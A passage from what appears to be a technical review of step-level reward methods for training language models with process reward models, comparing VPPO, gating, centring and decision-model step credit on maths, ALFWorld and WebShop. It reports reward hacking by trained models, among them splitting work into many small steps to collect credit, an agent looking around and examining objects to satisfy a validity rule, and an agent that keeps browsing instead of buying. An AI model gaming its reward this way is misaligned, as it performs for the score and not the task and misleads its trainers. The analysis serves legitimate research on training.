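| Six steps | +1.84 | +1.22 | +0.61 | 0 | −0.61 | −1.22 |

The PRM scored the steps equally, but training reinforces the opening of the longer solution more. A model could exploit this by splitting its steps, as in *ScalePRM*.

*VeriGate* proves that its advantages don't change if every sum $c_{i,j}$ in a group rises by the same amount, and presents this as protection against stylistic habits that raise PRM scores. But such a habit would raise the score of each step, so earlier sums, which include more steps, would rise more. If it adds 0.1 to every step of a six-step solution, the first sum rises by 0.6 and the last by 0.1. The proof doesn't cover this case or a habit that appears in only some of the rollouts.

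The restriction also means that the PRM is the only source of training signal on the problems where it is least reliable. In the paper's plots, PRM scores match correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where all-wrong groups are most common. The method also divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify noise in those scores. A minimum value for the standard deviation, or a small weight applied after the division, would limit the effect of that noise.

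### Credit for the correct opening

Liu and colleagues use the PRM only to find the first wrong step. Their method, VPPO, credits part of a wrong solution and discourages the rest. Before subtracting a baseline, it gives each piece of text the value

$$v = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{in a correct solution} \\ \alpha & \text{in the credited opening of a wrong solution} \\ 0 & \text{in the rest of a wrong solution} \end{cases}$$

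with $\alpha = 0.5$. The baseline is the average value over the group, counting each solution equally. The method doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

If the first 34% of every wrong solution is correct, which was the average in the researchers' sample, a group of eight gets these advantages:

| Correct solutions in the group | Correct solution | Correct opening of a wrong one | Rest of a wrong one |
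|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 1 | +0.73 | +0.23 | −0.27 |
| 4 | +0.42 | −0.09 | −0.59 |

When every solution in a group is wrong, training reinforces the openings and discourages what follows the first mistake. As correct solutions become more common, the baseline rises and the credit for openings can turn negative. For more capable models, the researchers suggest setting these negative advantages to 0.

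Giving step credit to a wrong solution also helps when it begins the same way as a right one. An outcome reward encourages the shared opening in the right solution and discourages it in the wrong one, whereas VPPO can credit it in both.

The researchers compared VPPO with two methods that turn step scores into a single number for the whole solution. One mixes in the average PRM score, and the other gives credit to a wrong solution based on its share of correct steps. The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics problems.

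| Model | Outcome only | Average PRM score mixed in | Credit by share of correct steps | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

VPPO improved on the outcome reward by less than two points, but it did so for all three models. Models trained with it also solved more problems when given many attempts. Averaged over two years of the AIME, pass@128 rose from 49.9% to 53.4% for the smaller base model and from 53.3% to 59.9% for the larger. By contrast, rewarding tidy traces in Countdown reduced the number of puzzles the model could solve.

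Crediting whole solutions by their share of correct steps mostly failed. A wrong solution could earn at most about 0.00005, which is negligible next to the 1 point for a correct answer, but GRPO can magnify even differences this small when every solution in a group is wrong. The column is therefore close to a test of using step scores only in all-wrong groups, with one number for each solution. Comparing it with the VPPO column suggests that it matters where in a wrong solution the credit goes.

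In theory, crediting correct openings could greatly reduce the number of samples needed for training. Liu and colleagues analyse an idealised tree of reasoning steps, $H$ steps deep, in which few paths lead to the answer. They prove that learning from the outcome alone takes at least about $2^H/H$ samples, while learning with credit for correct openings takes about $H$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 20 steps, $2^H/H$ is about 52,000. Credit for openings helps because the model can find the path one step at a time instead of having to find all of it by luck. But the credited openings must lie on a path to the answer. If the checker also credits valid steps into dead ends, the model can learn to take those instead.

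VPPO depends on finding the first mistake accurately. The researchers treat a step as wrong if its PRM score is below 0.8, a cut-off they chose on ProcessBench. Among that benchmark's 1,700 solutions with wrong answers, the PRM had these results:

| PRM's first detected error | Share of solutions |
|---|---|
| In the right place | 63.2% |
| Too early | 25.0% |
| Too late | 7.3% |
| None found | 4.5% |

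If the PRM finds no error in a wrong solution, VPPO gives the solution no credit. This rule keeps the model from learning to give empty replies, which contain no error to find and which made other PRM-based training collapse. The researchers also consider it harmless for the PRM to flag an error too early, because no wrong step gets credit as a result. Early flagging does discourage the correct steps between the flagged step and the real error, but an outcome reward would do the same.

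When VPPO rewarded everything before the first error, the model still exploited the credit by dividing its work into many more steps. A large step containing a mistake earned nothing, but when the same work was split into small steps, those before the mistake earned credit. The researchers responded by withholding credit from the last part of each correct opening, a stretch as long as the problem statement. This reduced the splitting and improved accuracy, although they acknowledge that they chose this length empirically and that it may not suit other tasks.

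### Useful steps after a mistake

Agents that act in an environment can often recover from a mistake, so a failed attempt can include useful steps after an error. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) credit every step separately in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and on the simulated shopping site WebShop. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups.

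A decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, estimated whether each step had made progress. For step $k$ of attempt $i$, with probability $p_{i,k}$, the advantage became

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + w\,\frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the probabilities in the group, and $w$ is a weight. The minimum of 0.1 keeps tiny differences from becoming large advantages.

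| Test | Outcome only | With step credit |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| WebShop | 59.1% | 72.2% |

These gains are much larger than those in mathematics. The ALFWorld figures are averages over three training runs. In the groups where every attempt failed, steps that reached a new place, opened something or handled an object made up about a fifth of all steps but nearly all of the top-scoring tenth of steps.

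In another run, a simple rule replaced the decision model. A step earned 1 if it was valid, had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step with the same result, and 0 otherwise. This is close to a test of local validity. After 60 rounds, success in familiar rooms was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with no step credit and 72.1% with the decision model. Under the rule, the agent looked around, checked its inventory and examined objects more often, which satisfied the rule but did nothing for the task. There was only one run for each reward, but the differences are large and the change in behaviour explains them.

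On WebShop, even the decision model's credit was misleading at first. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored low and searching scored high, and training taught the agent to keep browsing and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with other purchases. They warn that their credit isn't potential-based shaping and can change the behaviour that training settles on.

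Failed attempts in these tasks probably contain more steps worth crediting than wrong solutions in Countdown do. An agent that goes to the wrong cupboard can walk back, and the failed attempts in the published examples ran out of steps. In Countdown without backtracking, a single valid step can make the puzzle unsolvable. The decision model also had access to the outcome of each attempt, which makes it easier to identify steps that did not help.

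### The same all-wrong group under each policy

Suppose a group contains only the three wrong attempts to make 24 from 2, 3, 7 and 8. One opens with 8 × 3 = 24. Another opens with 8 − 2 = 6 but ends at 25. The last takes all the right steps but gives 4 × 6 as its answer. Each attempt has three steps and an answer line, all of equal length. An exact solver gives a step a score of 1 if the target is still reachable after it and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer line gets 0.

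The table applies each method's formula to these scores. It leaves out PROGRS's adjustment for uneven scores and VPPO's shortening of the credited opening.

| Line | Gating | Centring (times $\lambda$) | Later-step sums | Correct opening | Separate steps (times $w$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 3 = 24 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.61 | −0.17 | −0.71 |
| 8 − 2 = 6, before ending at 25 | 0 | −0.08 | +0.44 | +0.33 | +1.41 |
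| 6 × 3 = 18, in the same solution | 0 | −0.08 | −0.61 | −0.17 | −0.71 |
| 8 − 2 = 6, before answering 4 × 6 | 0 | +0.42 | +2.53 | +0.33 | +1.41 |
| The answer 4 × 6 | 0 | +0.42 | −0.61 | −0.17 | −0.71 |

With accurate reachability scores, gating gets no training signal from the group. The three methods that credit parts of a solution all encourage the good opening and discourage the dead ends and the faulty answer line. Centring gives each solution one number, so it encourages the answer 4 × 6 along with the steps before it, and slightly discourages a good opening in the solution that ends at 25.

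If the score measures only local validity, every step gets 1, so the three solutions have identical step scores. Gating and centring then give 8 × 3 = 24 an advantage of 0. That step gets +0.13 from crediting the correct opening, +0.58$w$ from separate step credit and +1.34 from the later-step sums, and 8 − 2 = 6 gets the same advantage in each case. A developer whose checker tests only validity therefore loses little by gating, except when the model still makes many arithmetic errors, but one with an exact solver has good reason to credit the useful steps of wrong solutions.
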